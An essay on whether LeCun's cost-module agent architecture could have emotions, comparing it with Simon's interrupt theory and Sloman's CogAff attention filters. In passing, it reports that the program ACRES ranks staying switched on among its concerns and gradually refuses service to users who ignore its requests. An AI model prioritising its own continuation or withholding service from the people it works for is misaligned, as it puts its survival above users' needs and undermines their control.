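# Emotions as interrupts and reconfigurers, and whether an AI agent's cost module could play their part

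## An agent that plans by minimising cost, and the claim that it has emotions

Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for well over a century about the nature of emotions such as fear, anger, grief and joy. Much of the disagreement is about which part of an emotional episode is the emotion. Someone who hears glass break downstairs at night judges that something is wrong. They also stop reading, strain to hear, forget about tomorrow's meeting and get ready to run or shout. Some theories identify the fear with the judgement, while others identify it with the changes in the person's thinking and readiness to act. The second view was developed mostly by Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on the design of minds, and the psychologist Nico Frijda.

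*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an autonomous agent that provides a modern test case for this dispute. The agent chooses its actions to keep a number, its cost, low, and Yann LeCun thinks that agents of this kind will have something equivalent to emotions. That is at least reasonable if emotions are assessments, but it is much less clear that a number is enough if they are what Simon, Sloman and Frijda took them to be.

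### The modules

LeCun calls his text a position paper. He says that other people had already formulated almost all of its ideas, and that his proposal is a way to fit them together. He also expected that building the whole thing would probably take many years. The design has six modules:

- The perception module turns signals from sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts which states would follow from a given sequence of actions.
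- The cost module maps any state, real or imagined, to one number, the energy, which LeCun glosses as the agent's "discomfort".
- The short-term memory keeps past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the ones it settles on to the motors.
- The configurator takes input from all the other modules and sets them up for the task at hand.

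All the modules are differentiable, which means roughly that the agent can work out how a small change in a planned action would change the final cost. This makes the planning procedure possible.

### Planning, and reacting without a plan

LeCun describes two ways for the agent to get from perception to action. He names them Mode-1 and Mode-2, after the fast "System 1" and the slow, deliberate "System 2" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Mode-2 is the planning mode, and one pass through it goes like this:

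1. The perception module encodes the sensor input x as a state s[0]. The cost module scores that state, and the agent stores the score.
2. The actor proposes a first draft of a plan, a sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T].
3. The world model simulates the plan. Starting from s[0], it predicts each next state from the last state and the action taken in it: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to a total for the plan, F(x) = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).
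5. The actor improves the plan. It uses the gradient of the total cost, the direction in which changing the actions would lower the sum fastest, to produce a cheaper sequence. Steps 2 to 5 may have to repeat several times.
6. The actor sends the first action of the cheapest plan, or the first few, to the motors. Then the whole procedure starts again from a fresh percept.
7. The agent stores the states and their costs in short-term memory, where they later serve to train part of the cost module.

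Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room. It first plans a straight path, but the world model predicts the robot's hip hitting a chair, and that state gets a high energy. The actor adjusts the path until the total energy stops falling. The robot takes one step, looks again and replans, so if a cat walks into the path, the next round of planning accounts for it. LeCun notes that control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. In his version, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function, whereas in classical control theory an engineer would write both down.

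The gradient in step 5 is optional. If the robot has to choose between going left and going right, there may be no smooth slope to follow, so LeCun also allows other kinds of search, such as dynamic programming or a search through a tree of possible moves. The choice of search method matters little for the question of emotion, because in every version the cost module scores states and the actor responds to the scores.

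Mode-1 skips nearly all of this. A policy module, which is part of the actor, maps the state directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), in a single pass. The cost module still scores the state and the agent still stores the score, but the score does not affect the action taken at that moment. LeCun wants Mode-1 because planning takes a lot of computation and the agent has only one world model "engine", so it can plan only one complex task at a time. Several policy modules can run at once. To train one, the agent plans in Mode-2 and adjusts the module until its output comes close to the planned actions. LeCun (2022) called this "compiling" Mode-2 into Mode-1 in slides shown at a colloquium that April.

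Fear fits this design slightly awkwardly. People tend to think of fear as fast, but in the agent's fast mode the cost module does not choose the action. What the agent learned from earlier costs may still have shaped the policy.

### The cost

The number that the agent tries to keep low has a simple form. Putting LeCun's three equations into one gives

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

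Here s is a state of the world that the perception module has just estimated or the world model has predicted, and C(s) is its energy. Low energy is good. The first sum is the intrinsic cost. Each of its k terms IC_i(s) is a fixed function, with weight u_i, that scores the state for one kind of trouble or satisfaction. The second sum is the trainable cost, which LeCun also calls the critic. Each of its l terms TC_j(s) is a learned function, with weight v_j, that predicts future intrinsic cost from the present state. The configurator sets all the weights.

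LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost terms for a robot include force overloads, dangerous heat or chemicals, and low energy reserves, which he likens to pain, "instinctive fears" and hunger. He would also allow terms that reward standing up, seeking human company, or curiosity. The designer writes these terms, and LeCun insists that the agent must not be able to change them by learning, because it might then drift into bad behaviour.

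The critic learns from memory, where the agent stores each state s_τ with the time τ and the intrinsic cost at that time. In training, the critic retrieves an old state and tries to predict the intrinsic cost after a delay δ. In the simplest scheme, it adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error ||IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)||². Its output, TC(s_τ), is therefore a forecast of discomfort, so the agent doesn't have to run the world model far into the future. The configurator can also use the critic to point the agent at a subgoal.

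In an invented example, a robot is in a state with a joint-strain score of 0.2, a low-battery score of 0.6 and a critic's forecast of 0.5. With every weight at 1, the energy, which is the weighted sum of these terms, is 1.3. If the configurator lowers the weight on the battery term to 0.1, the energy of the same state falls to 0.76. The fixed function that scores the battery still returns 0.6, but the shortage now counts for much less when the robot compares plans. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must stay immutable but lets the configurator modulate the weights of its terms, so his rule must apply to the terms and not to their weights. The total also doesn't show whether an energy of 1.3 comes from a strained joint, an empty battery or a bad forecast.

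### What LeCun claims about emotions

LeCun makes the claim near the end of the paper, where he compares his modules with parts of the mammalian brain, a comparison he calls "somewhat speculative". In animals and humans, "instantaneous" emotions such as pain, pleasure and hunger may come from brain structures that act like the intrinsic cost. Others, such as fear or elation, may come from structures that anticipate outcomes, as the critic does. Because a cost module drives the behaviour of agents of this type, he concludes that they "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions", produced, as in animals, by an intrinsic cost or a critic's anticipation of outcomes.

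The hedging is uneven. Both statements about brains contain "may", and the cost module only "suggests" the conclusion, but the conclusion itself contains "inevitably". The passage gives examples and a mechanism but doesn't define emotion, so a reader has to infer from the examples what "equivalent" requires. On the most natural reading, a machine state is equivalent to fear if it arises as fear does, from predicting a bad outcome. That condition concerns only the state's origin and doesn't cover what the state does next.

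LeCun has since repeated the claim in a somewhat stronger form. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, he argued on a panel at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg Center that future systems will need emotions to set goals and understand consequences, and that emotions are an "inseparable component of their design". The report is undated, but comes from the time when o3 was OpenAI's latest model. In the 2022 paper, he claimed that such an agent would turn out to have emotions, not that it needed them.

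LeCun returned to the subject in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, hosted by the New York arts and science centre Pioneer Works. The recording, *Do LLMs Understand?*, is dated 23 December 2025. In notes on the debate, Thoughtful Technologist reports him as saying that AI systems will have emotions "as anticipation of outcomes". If the notes are accurate, this description includes only the critic's half of his 2022 account and omits pain and hunger. But a one-line summary by an audience member is weak evidence that he changed his mind, and he may have been brief.

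The 2026 sources offer less on this claim. In a long interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun, by now executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, discusses world models and planning by optimisation again but does not mention emotions. He explains curiosity, without emotional vocabulary, as acting where one's own predictions are uncertain in order to correct them. The cost function is still central to his thinking. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, reports that he advocates "objective-driven AI", in which an agent searches for actions that satisfy a goal and a set of safety constraints, and concedes that designers might get the cost function wrong. He does not withdraw his 2022 claim in either source, and his 2022 statement of it remains the fullest.

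### Emotion, affect and feeling

Whether the claim is right depends on what an emotion is, and theories of emotion fall into three main families. Feeling theories identify an emotion with a conscious experience. William James, their best-known defender, held that fear is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, such as a pounding heart and shaking. Evaluative theories identify an emotion with an assessment of how good or bad things are, or derive it from one, so fear is or comes from taking something to be dangerous. Motivational theories identify an emotion with a state that pushes towards some kind of action, so fear is a motivation to get away.

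LeCun's account belongs with the evaluative theories, since it derives emotions from a score and the forecast of a score. His opponents here hold a view close to the motivational theories but somewhat broader, which one can call a functional control theory of emotion. They identify an emotion by how it affects the control of thought and action. These effects include pushing a person to act, interrupting a train of thought and fixing attention on one thing.

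A second, equally important distinction is between affect and emotion. Affect covers anything with a positive or negative character, including pains, pleasures, moods, cravings and likings as well as emotions. An emotion is an episode that usually has a beginning and an end and is about something in particular, as fear is about a noise downstairs. A low mood, by contrast, can last for weeks and be about nothing much. Most emotion researchers would class pain as a sensation with affect and hunger as a drive, rather than as emotions. So two of LeCun's three examples of instantaneous emotions are probably not emotions in this narrower sense, and the third, pleasure, is doubtful. Fear and elation are better examples, and both depend on the critic.

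One could still take a middle position, that a cost module gives an agent the functional counterpart of affect but not of fear. It would have the counterpart of affect because the module sorts states into better and worse and the agent acts on the sorting.

The term "functional counterpart" deliberately leaves out feeling. A state's functional role consists of what causes it and what it then does to the rest of the system. The evaluative theories and the functional control theories at issue disagree about which role makes a state an emotion, and one can compare them on that point without deciding whether a machine, or an insect, feels anything. A feeling theorist will think that this misses the main thing, since on a feeling theory neither a score nor an interruption is enough without the experience. LeCun treats consciousness as a separate and "rather speculative" topic and says that he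 will not guess whether his architecture could have anything like it, so his claim is most fairly read as one about function.

### The argument against the claim

Someone who holds a functional control theory can object to LeCun in four steps:

1. For a state to be an emotion, it must interrupt what the agent is doing, capture its attention, shift its priorities or reconfigure the system as a whole.
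2. A cost module only scores states.
3. Scoring alone does none of the things in premise 1.
4. So a cost module alone is not enough for emotion.

The argument is valid, or nearly so, so the dispute is over the premises. An evaluative theorist will reject premise 1, because on that view interrupting and reordering are common effects of an emotion, and a fear that happened to disrupt nothing would still be fear. The "or" in premise 1 makes it easier to accept, because people who disagree about which of the four roles is essential can all agree to it. But it also makes premise 3 harder to defend, because the objection fails if the cost module plays even one of the four.

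Premise 2 looks safe, since the module is by definition a function from states to numbers. But LeCun writes that the cost module drives behaviour "by searching for optimal actions", and in his architecture the actor does the searching. A charitable reading is that the emotion belongs to the loop of cost module, world model and actor. The interesting question is then how a high score affects the other modules, for instance when the actor uses its gradient to revise the plan.

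For example, the robot might be planning how to stack some boxes when its battery begins to run down. The low-battery term rises, every predicted state gets a slightly higher cost, and the lowest-cost plan may shift towards quicker stacking. If the term is heavy enough, the lowest-cost plan may be to leave the boxes and go to the charger. From the outside that might look just like an interruption. But an interrupt in the strict sense is a signal that can suspend a process that did not request it, and the planner requested this score, in step 4 of the loop. The two sides disagree in large part over whether this difference matters, given that the robot ends up at the charger either way.

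Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion does not contradict LeCun's claim, because he was speaking of whole agents and his agent contains more than a cost module. The obvious way to defend his claim is to say that the configurator supplies what the cost module lacks. The configurator primes perception to pick out what is relevant, adjusts the attention circuits of the other modules and sets the weights in the cost, which is close to the list in premise 1.

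But LeCun describes the configurator as setting the agent up for a task, and he doesn't describe a bad score making the agent drop one task for another. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module of the design and says he has not specified how it would find subgoals and configure the agent to pursue them. So if the repair works, the equivalent of fear in such an agent depends on both the cost module and the configurator, and the word "inevitably" depends on a part of the design that LeCun left open.

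## Simon's theory of emotion as interruption

The idea that an emotion interrupts what the mind is doing comes mainly from a short paper by Herbert Simon (1967), *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, which responded to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. In 1963 Neisser had argued that no existing or planned program thought as people do. He said that human thinking begins in close association with emotions, and that almost everything people do serves several motives at once. Simon agreed that the programs of the day lacked both features and tried to show how a theory of the mind as an information processor could include them. He used one set of mechanisms for the many motives and a separate one for emotion. LeCun's cost module looks much more like the mechanisms for motives.

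### Many needs and one processor

Simon assumed that the central nervous system is basically serial, meaning it does only a few things at a time. He estimated that in a tenth of a second, its processes affect about seven "chunks", or familiar units such as a digit or a short word. His main evidence was how little people can attend to at once. He also argued that if many parts worked in parallel and depended on each other's results, something would have to coordinate them, and the coordinator would work serially.

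His second assumption was that a hierarchy of goals governs behaviour. A program for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls a program for walking one block, which calls for a step with the left foot and then the right. Everything such a system does serves the top goal, so it can look far more single-minded than a person. A person giving a lecture watches the listeners' faces while explaining something, and may also be trying to impress them.

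Simon thought that a serial system could handle many needs all the same, partly because its goals end and make room for others. A program working on a goal can stop in four ways:

- Achievement: it finds the proof or the checkmate it was looking for.
- Satisficing, Simon's word for settling for what is good enough: it finds a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: it runs out of time, and perhaps takes the best option so far.
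- Discouragement: it has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed.

Impatience and discouragement sound like emotions, but here they are only stopping rules.

If a new need arises while the agent is busy, the goal of meeting it can wait in a queue until the current program stops. This works if the needs together take up a small part of the agent's time and each goal arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start well before starvation, and how long before depends on how much food the body stores and how long it usually takes to find more. Needs that recur on a schedule, such as sleep, can have fixed time slots instead.

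The agent can also serve several goals with a single action by testing possible solutions against several criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger only by dressing for dinner and eating legally acquired roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as "the goal" and thought one could equally well say that the man's goal was to dine in his dinner jacket. The chess programs of the time already chose moves this way, by evaluating the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move.

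Simon concluded that a serial processor can respond to many needs "without requiring any special mechanisms to represent affect or emotion". He used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time, and he applied the term to all the arrangements for responding to those needs.

LeCun's cost function also tests plans against several criteria at once, so under Simon's division it belongs to motivation. Simon was mostly thinking of criteria that a solution either meets or fails, whereas LeCun's terms trade off against one another, but Simon's conclusion doesn't depend on how the criteria combine. On this view, a designer could write every term of the intrinsic cost, train the critic and tune all the weights without adding an emotion.

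### The interrupt system

A queue is no use when waiting is fatal. Someone who is working out a proof when the kitchen catches fire can't put the fire on a list of things to do afterwards. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, with two requirements:

1. Some processing must go on continuously, or almost continuously, to notice conditions that call for an interruption.
2. The noticing program must be able to interrupt the programs under way and set them aside when it meets an urgent need of high priority. The agent may resume them later or abandon them.

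EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's simulation of how people memorize lists of nonsense syllables, already had a simple mechanism of this kind. It detected when the drum displaying the syllables turned, and could interrupt its learning to attend to the new syllable.

For needs such as hunger and thirst, Simon described a threshold. The level of each drive rises with the hours since the agent last met the need, and it rises faster for needs with smaller stores. He gave no formula, but the simplest version would be

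$$d_i(h) = \frac{h}{S_i}, \qquad \text{interrupt when } d_i(h) \ge \theta_i$$

Here h is the number of hours since the agent last met need i, S_i is the number of hours a full store lasts, and θ_i is the threshold. Suppose a robot's battery lasts 10 hours and its lubricant 200, and both thresholds are 0.8. The need to recharge will interrupt the robot's work after 8 hours, and the need for lubricant after 160. Until then, each need is an ordinary motive that can wait in the queue.

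Simon distinguished three classes of urgent need. Some come from uncertain events in the environment, which we notice more readily if they are intense and unexpected, like a loud bang. Others are physiological, and usually arise when the body is about to run out of something. The third class comes from associations in memory. Simon's example is the arousal of anxiety, and another is a traveller on a train suddenly wondering whether the stove is still on.

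An interrupting stimulus replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the autonomic nervous system (which controls such things as heart rate), and produces feelings. Simon thought that these effects came in roughly that order. He took arousal to be a result of the change in the brain and not its cause, and cited evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after much of the connection between the central and autonomic nervous systems is destroyed. He assumed that the feelings came from sensing the arousal. His paper is mostly about the replacement of goals, the only one of these effects that a machine without a body like ours could obviously have.

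The interruption is usually useful. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and starts a long, organised sequence of actions. Interruption becomes harmful when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because the stimulus then keeps interrupting the response too. Someone in a panic may start for the door, turn back for the phone and reach neither.

In Simon's theory, learning can change emotion in two ways. Stimuli can gain or lose the power to interrupt, and the agent can acquire better responses to interruptions. His example is a novice cyclist trying to hold a conversation. She keeps breaking off to attend to the road, and at first she also overcorrects, which causes another interruption. With practice she stops breaking off, because the two activities have become one program whose goal is to carry on the conversation while keeping her balance. The signs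 of emotion become rarer as the interruptions do.

Simon applied the same idea to social life. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's environment, which would explain why dealing with them is so emotional. As people grow up, they learn more cues that call for interruption, but they also learn to anticipate others and forestall the interruption. Simon admitted that his theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger, and noted only that, by common observation, emotionality in social situations seems to increase through adolescence and then decline. This is less impressive than the cyclist example, since the theory would have fitted the opposite pattern too.

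### Polling, and what the cyclist implies

LeCun's agent seems to fail Simon's first requirement because nothing in it runs alongside the planner to detect trouble. The planner has to request each score, which programmers call polling.

Simon said that the noticing would run largely in parallel with the main program, but he added that a single serial processor could achieve this by switching rapidly between the two. Most computer processors also detect interrupts by checking for them between instructions, and the running program has no part in the check. So an agent that looks for trouble at intervals could still have an interrupt system.

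The intervals do have to be short. If an agent checks every Δ seconds and needs r seconds to respond, the worst case is a danger that begins just after a check. The agent then avoids harm only if Δ + r is less than the time until harm. A box falling from a two-metre shelf lands in a little over 0.6 seconds. A robot that scores its real surroundings only at the start of a two-second planning pass will often react too late, but a faster cycle could fix this without a new kind of architecture.

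It therefore matters less than it seemed that the planner requested the score. Simon's second requirement, the power to set a task aside, is harder for LeCun's agent to meet because LeCun left that part of the design open.

The cyclist also gives a reason to doubt the word "inevitably". Once she is skilled, keeping her balance is a side condition on everything else she does, much as a joint-strain term is a side condition on every plan that LeCun's robot considers. Simon counted this as a reason for emotion to decline, since he associated emotionality with urgent needs that arise unexpectedly and in unfamiliar circumstances. So on Simon's theory, the better a designer foresees a robot's troubles and writes them into its cost, the fewer emotions the robot should have. It would have them mainly when its planning failed to keep up with events.

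### Detecting a threat and being afraid

The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen makes the same point about planning in a current restatement of the theory, the chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts* in his book about suffering, *Painful Intelligence*. He suggests that an agent with unlimited knowledge and computation might not need emotions, because its planner would find the best action. Real agents have limited information and computing time, so they need to monitor for unexpected events and change their plans when one happens. They also need to commit to a plan, since an agent that keeps switching gets nothing done, and interrupts keep that commitment from being blind.

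Hyvärinen defines a threat as a prediction of possible frustration, and he distinguishes detecting one from fear. Suppose you are walking home, planning dinner, when a car comes fast towards you. Your perceptual system has to detect the possible danger and broadcast it to the rest of the system, so that you stop thinking about dinner, stop following your route and use everything you have to get out of the way. Fear includes this broadcast. Detecting a threat is an essential part of what produces fear, but whether it triggers an interrupt depends on a further evaluation of how important and urgent the threat is.

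On Hyvärinen's distinction, the critic lets LeCun's agent detect threats, but the agent would still need something that decides whether to raise the alarm and can raise it.

Hyvärinen uses burglar alarms to explain why the decision to interrupt is a separate problem. If a designer rewards an alarm only for catching burglars, the best policy is to go off at the slightest hint of one. If the designer then heavily rewards it for not giving false alarms, the best policy is to stay silent for ever. In the standard mathematics of such systems, if p is the probability of a real danger, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm, the alarm should go off when

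$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off once the probability of danger passes 1 per cent, but if the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Two agents with the same forecast of danger can therefore differ in whether they interrupt themselves. F includes the value of whatever the agent would have to drop, which fits Simon's prediction that a rat with a stronger original drive should be less sensitive to interruption.

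An evaluative theorist could reply that importance and urgency are evaluations too, so Hyvärinen has only added a second assessment to the first. I think this is half right, because the decision to interrupt does rest on an assessment. But a system could make that assessment accurately without anything happening as a result, and you would then go on planning dinner as the car approached.

Hyvärinen treats an emotion as a complex of several components, including facial expression, bodily changes and conscious experience, and concentrates on the computational component, interruption. He also applies the idea beyond the usual list of emotions. He considers pain the strongest interrupt, although he doesn't call it an emotion, and says a sudden craving for chocolate in a supermarket interrupts in much the same way as fear. Habits do not interrupt in this way. For example, nobody stops what they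 are doing because of an irresistible urge to hum.

### Interruptions without emotion

If an emotion is simply an interruption, there seem to be far too many emotions. A ringing phone can stop a conversation without anyone feeling or doing anything we would call emotional, and a computer's clock interrupts its processor a hundred or more times a second. Simon's own example has the same problem. EPAM met both requirements, in a small way, whenever the drum turned, but hardly anyone would say that it was startled. Yet in his conclusion Simon describes the mechanism as "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion".

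The philosopher Dylan Evans (2000) accepts all this, at least for living things and some programs, in his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Emotion*. He considers adding a clause to the theory to exclude hunger and pain, but can't find a principled one. He prefers to say that people are wrong to leave them out in everyday speech, and that worms have emotions too. He also attributes emotions to ACRES, a database program with a ranked list of concerns, beginning with staying switched on and getting fast input. ACRES checks the list now and again while someone is using it, and gradually refuses service to a user who ignores its requests. So Evans, like Simon, doesn't object to polling.

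Evans arranges the mind in layers so that not every mental process counts as an emotion. A lower layer can take control from a higher one, and the top layer, which runs by default, can't interrupt anything. Unemotional thinking happens in the top layer when no lower layer has taken control.

A scientific theory can reasonably correct ordinary usage a little, but a functional control theorist who wants to argue against LeCun can't use a definition of emotion this broad. If a clock tick were enough for emotion, LeCun's agent would have emotions simply because it ran on an ordinary computer, whatever its cost module did.

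A better reply to the clock objection is that Simon described emotion as interrupting the interpreter that manages the hierarchy of goals. A clock tick lets the operating system run for a moment and then returns the program to the exact instruction it had reached, so the agent's goals stay as they were. Interruptions like this, below the level of goals, don't count as emotional.

The phone is a harder case, because answering it does replace one goal with another. Suppose two people break off a conversation to answer a phone, and one of them has been waiting for news from a hospital. Both meet Simon's two requirements, but only one is afraid. An evaluative theorist will say the difference lies in what the call means to them. A defender of the interrupt theory can answer that the frightened person's thoughts had been returning to the hospital all day, and that she won't simply resume the conversation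 after the call. That seems true, but it makes the emotion depend on how persistently something interrupts and how much it changes, which goes beyond Simon's two requirements. Sloman's later work develops the point about persistence.

### Emotions without interruption

The opposite objection is that some emotions don't interrupt anything. Someone sitting contentedly in the garden after finishing work has no urgent need and has set nothing aside. Someone grieving may be sad for months and still cook, work and sleep for most of that time.

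Evans has an answer that works well for moods, which he treats as changes in the settings of the interrupt mechanisms. In an irritable mood, the threshold for anger is lower, and anger comes on faster and fades more slowly. A person can be in such a mood without being interrupted. One could extend this to contentment, as a state in which most of the thresholds are high, and to a lasting low mood. It works less well for grief, which is about a particular person and so isn't just a mood. A defender of Simon's theory can say that grief does interrupt people, each time a song or an empty chair brings the loss to mind, but this leaves out the sadness between those moments.

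Another answer is that these emotions lower the priority of a goal. The psychologist Charles Carver extended Simon's theory this way in 2003. He assumed that negative affect signals that a person is falling behind on a goal and should give it higher priority. He proposed that positive affect may signal that a goal is going better than expected and can be given lower priority, which frees attention for something else.

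Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010) tested the behavioural part of this proposal in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*. Twelve people with bipolar disorder and twelve with no history of mood disorder each chose three goals. Three times a day for 21 days, they reported their effort, their progress and the progress they expected next. The researchers compared progress with the earlier expectation and looked at how effort changed in the next period. On five-point scales, effort rose by about a quarter of a point for each point of shortfall and fell by about a third of a point for each point of unexpected progress. People with bipolar disorder eased off less after unexpected progress.

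This is modest support. The sample was small, and because the questions were about effort and progress, not feelings, the study doesn't show that positive affect caused anyone to ease off. Unexpected progress also probably tends to follow unusually hard work, after which effort would fall back towards normal anyway.

Even if Carver is right, his answer changes the theory. Easing off on a goal that is going well is close to satisficing, and giving up a goal that has failed is close to what Simon called discouragement. *On the Function of Boredom* describes functional accounts on which happiness indicates that a goal has succeeded and sadness that one has failed with no hope of recovery. These two signals correspond to Simon's mechanisms for ending goals, which he thought could work without emotion. So contentment and sadness would count as emotions because they change priorities, and the theory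 would have to drop its claim that an emotion is an interruption.

Evans follows the economist Robert Frank, who argues that emotions such as guilt and love help people make credible promises. A business partner who would feel guilty about cheating is safer to work with, even when nobody would find out, because he can't decide to switch the guilt off. Evans infers that guilt must be able to interrupt thought. But a person may be unable to control an emotion that never interrupts them. Guilt could make promises credible simply by making cheating less attractive whenever the person considered it, as a fixed term in a cost function would, and LeCun's agent can't switch off its intrinsic cost either.

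A defender of Simon's theory could also claim only that emotions are able to interrupt action. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon among the "conflict theories" (the psychologist George Mandler's label), which hold that emotions accompany interruptions and discrepancies among a person's goals. In a later definition that Evans quotes, Keith Oatley says only that an emotion gives some goals priority over others and *can* interrupt action. A quiet guilt or a steady love might fit that definition. But almost any motive can interrupt action if it becomes strong enough, so this version again risks counting too many things as emotions.

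In a footnote, Simon calls emotion "a mixed bag of phenomena" that may involve different mechanisms. He says his theory probably doesn't account for intense aesthetic emotion, such as people may have while listening to music, where the arousal of the autonomic nervous system doesn't come from an interruption.

The concession refutes the theory if it is meant as a definition of emotion, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that interruption is essential to fear, alarm and some kinds of anger. That claim is enough to raise a problem for LeCun, because fear is one of his two best examples. Elation, the other, is less clear. Someone who gets wonderful news may well be unable to keep working, but people can also be elated about something they have expected for weeks, and then there may be nothing to interrupt.

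## Sloman's architectures, insistence and loss of control

Sloman and Croucher argued in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that artificial agents would turn out to have emotions, four decades before LeCun came to much the same conclusion. LeCun's reason is that a cost module drives the agent's behaviour, whereas theirs was that a robot would have many motives and could attend to only a few at a time. They described emotions as arising when motives interfere with one another. The fulfilment or violation of one motive, real or imagined, can disturb processes that serve others.

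LeCun's agent also responds to imagined states, since its cost module scores the world model's predictions. It is less clear that a bad score could disturb anything.

Aaron Sloman took from Simon the idea that a limited processor with many needs must be open to interruption, and he spent decades studying what else a mind would have to contain for this to work. In 1991 he and his colleagues started the Cognition and Affect project. Luc Beaudoin's 1994 thesis on goal processing analysed how an agent generates goals and selects which ones to consider. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin applied the theory to grief in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (1996). Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz brought the work together in a 2003 chapter, *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*.

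### Three layers and an alarm system

The project produced a general scheme for describing minds, CogAff, and a more specific architecture for human-like minds, H-CogAff. CogAff is a grid with columns for perception, central processing and action. Its rows, or layers, are three kinds of process:

- Reactive processes respond directly to conditions inside or outside the agent, without comparing possible futures. Many of them can run at once.
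- Deliberative processes represent situations that don't exist yet, compare them and make plans. They are slow, and the agent can run only a few.
- Self-monitoring processes, which Sloman calls meta-management, keep track of the agent's own deliberation and partly control it. They allow someone to notice that she is going round in circles over a decision and put it off until tomorrow.

Suppose a woman is writing a letter when a smell of burning drifts in. In H-CogAff, roughly the following happens:

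1. Reactive mechanisms register the smell and generate a new motive, to find out what is burning. They run independently of deliberation, so she goes on writing meanwhile.
2. A fast mechanism gives the motive a level of insistence, which is its power to get attention.
3. An attention filter compares the insistence with a threshold. If the insistence is too low, the motive stays in the background.
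4. If the motive passes the filter, she considers it. She may go and look at once, finish her sentence first, or ignore the smell because a neighbour often burns his toast.
5. If she decides to ignore it, her self-monitoring helps to keep her mind on the letter.

Emergencies such as flames in the doorway need a faster response, so H-CogAff has alarm mechanisms whose signals affect the whole architecture at once. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, distinguish alarms set off by perception, such as seeing an angry glare, from alarms set off by thinking, such as suddenly realising that a plan could have a disastrous side effect. They suggest that an alarm can make the agent more vigilant and change how carefully it deliberates and how abstractly it thinks.

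Sloman's reactive and deliberative layers closely resemble LeCun's Mode-1 and Mode-2, and the self-monitoring layer partly resembles his configurator. But LeCun describes nothing that generates new motives while the planner is busy, filters them, or raises an alarm.

### The attention filter

The filter exists because deliberation is scarce. In its simplest form, a motive m gets through at time t when

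$$I(m) > \theta(t)$$

where I(m) is the motive's insistence and θ(t) is the threshold, which changes with what the agent is doing.

In an example from Beaudoin and his co-authors, a hungry agent detects a rare source of energy while it is under attack. Suppose the motive to approach the source has an insistence of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.3 during routine work and 0.8 during an attack. During routine work, the agent would stop and consider a detour. During the attack, the motive falls below the threshold, so the agent may never notice it and doesn't weigh energy against safety. LeCun's planner, by contrast, adds the low-battery term to the cost of every predicted state, even during an attack, unless the configurator has set that term's weight to zero.

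*A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes insistence as a heuristic measure of a goal's importance and urgency, which the agent computes very quickly. Working out how much a motive really matters would take deliberation, which the filter is there to protect, so the agent relies on rules of thumb. As a result, a motive that it has already considered and rejected may keep coming back.

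A single threshold is a simplification. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that an agent may have different rules for different situations, and that insistence need not be an explicit number. A parent may learn to see certain situations as dangerous to a child, and these perceptions may then be able to get attention whatever else is going on.

### The jingle and the tax return

Beaudoin's thesis separates insistence from three other properties of a motive. Importance is how much it matters whether the agent achieves what the motive is for. Urgency is how soon the agent must act. Intensity is how strongly the motive drives behaviour. Two everyday cases show how far these can come apart:

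| | Importance | Urgency | Intensity | Insistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jingle that keeps running through someone's head | None | None | None | High |
| A tax return due in three months | High | Low for now | Low | Low |

The jingle is what Beaudoin and his co-authors call an earworm, their extreme case of a motivator that is insistent without being important, urgent or intense. ("Motivator" is their broad term for states that tend to distract deliberation and give rise to explicit motives.) The jingle takes up some of the person's attention without driving her to do anything. Addictions, by contrast, involve motives that are both insistent and intense, though an addict may judge that satisfying the craving is not important at all.

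One number can't represent both importance and insistence. Suppose a single score s did both jobs, so that an agent attended to any motive that scored above θ and judged motives with higher scores to matter more. A woman is driving home with the jingle in her head and hasn't thought about her tax return all week, so

$$s(\text{jingle}) > \theta \ge s(\text{tax})$$

But she thinks the tax return matters more than the jingle, which requires

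$$s(\text{tax}) > s(\text{jingle})$$

No assignment of scores satisfies both conditions, even if the score can change from moment to moment and rises when someone asks her about her taxes. A minute after answering, she may have forgotten the tax return again but still think it matters just as much. The score would then have to fall because she has stopped attending to the tax return, and also stay the same because her judgement hasn't changed.

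In LeCun's cost module, the closest things to motives are the separate terms in its sum. Raising a term's weight makes it count for more in the choice of plan, as importance does. Using a weight to give the agent an earworm would therefore also make it willing to act for the sake of the jingle.

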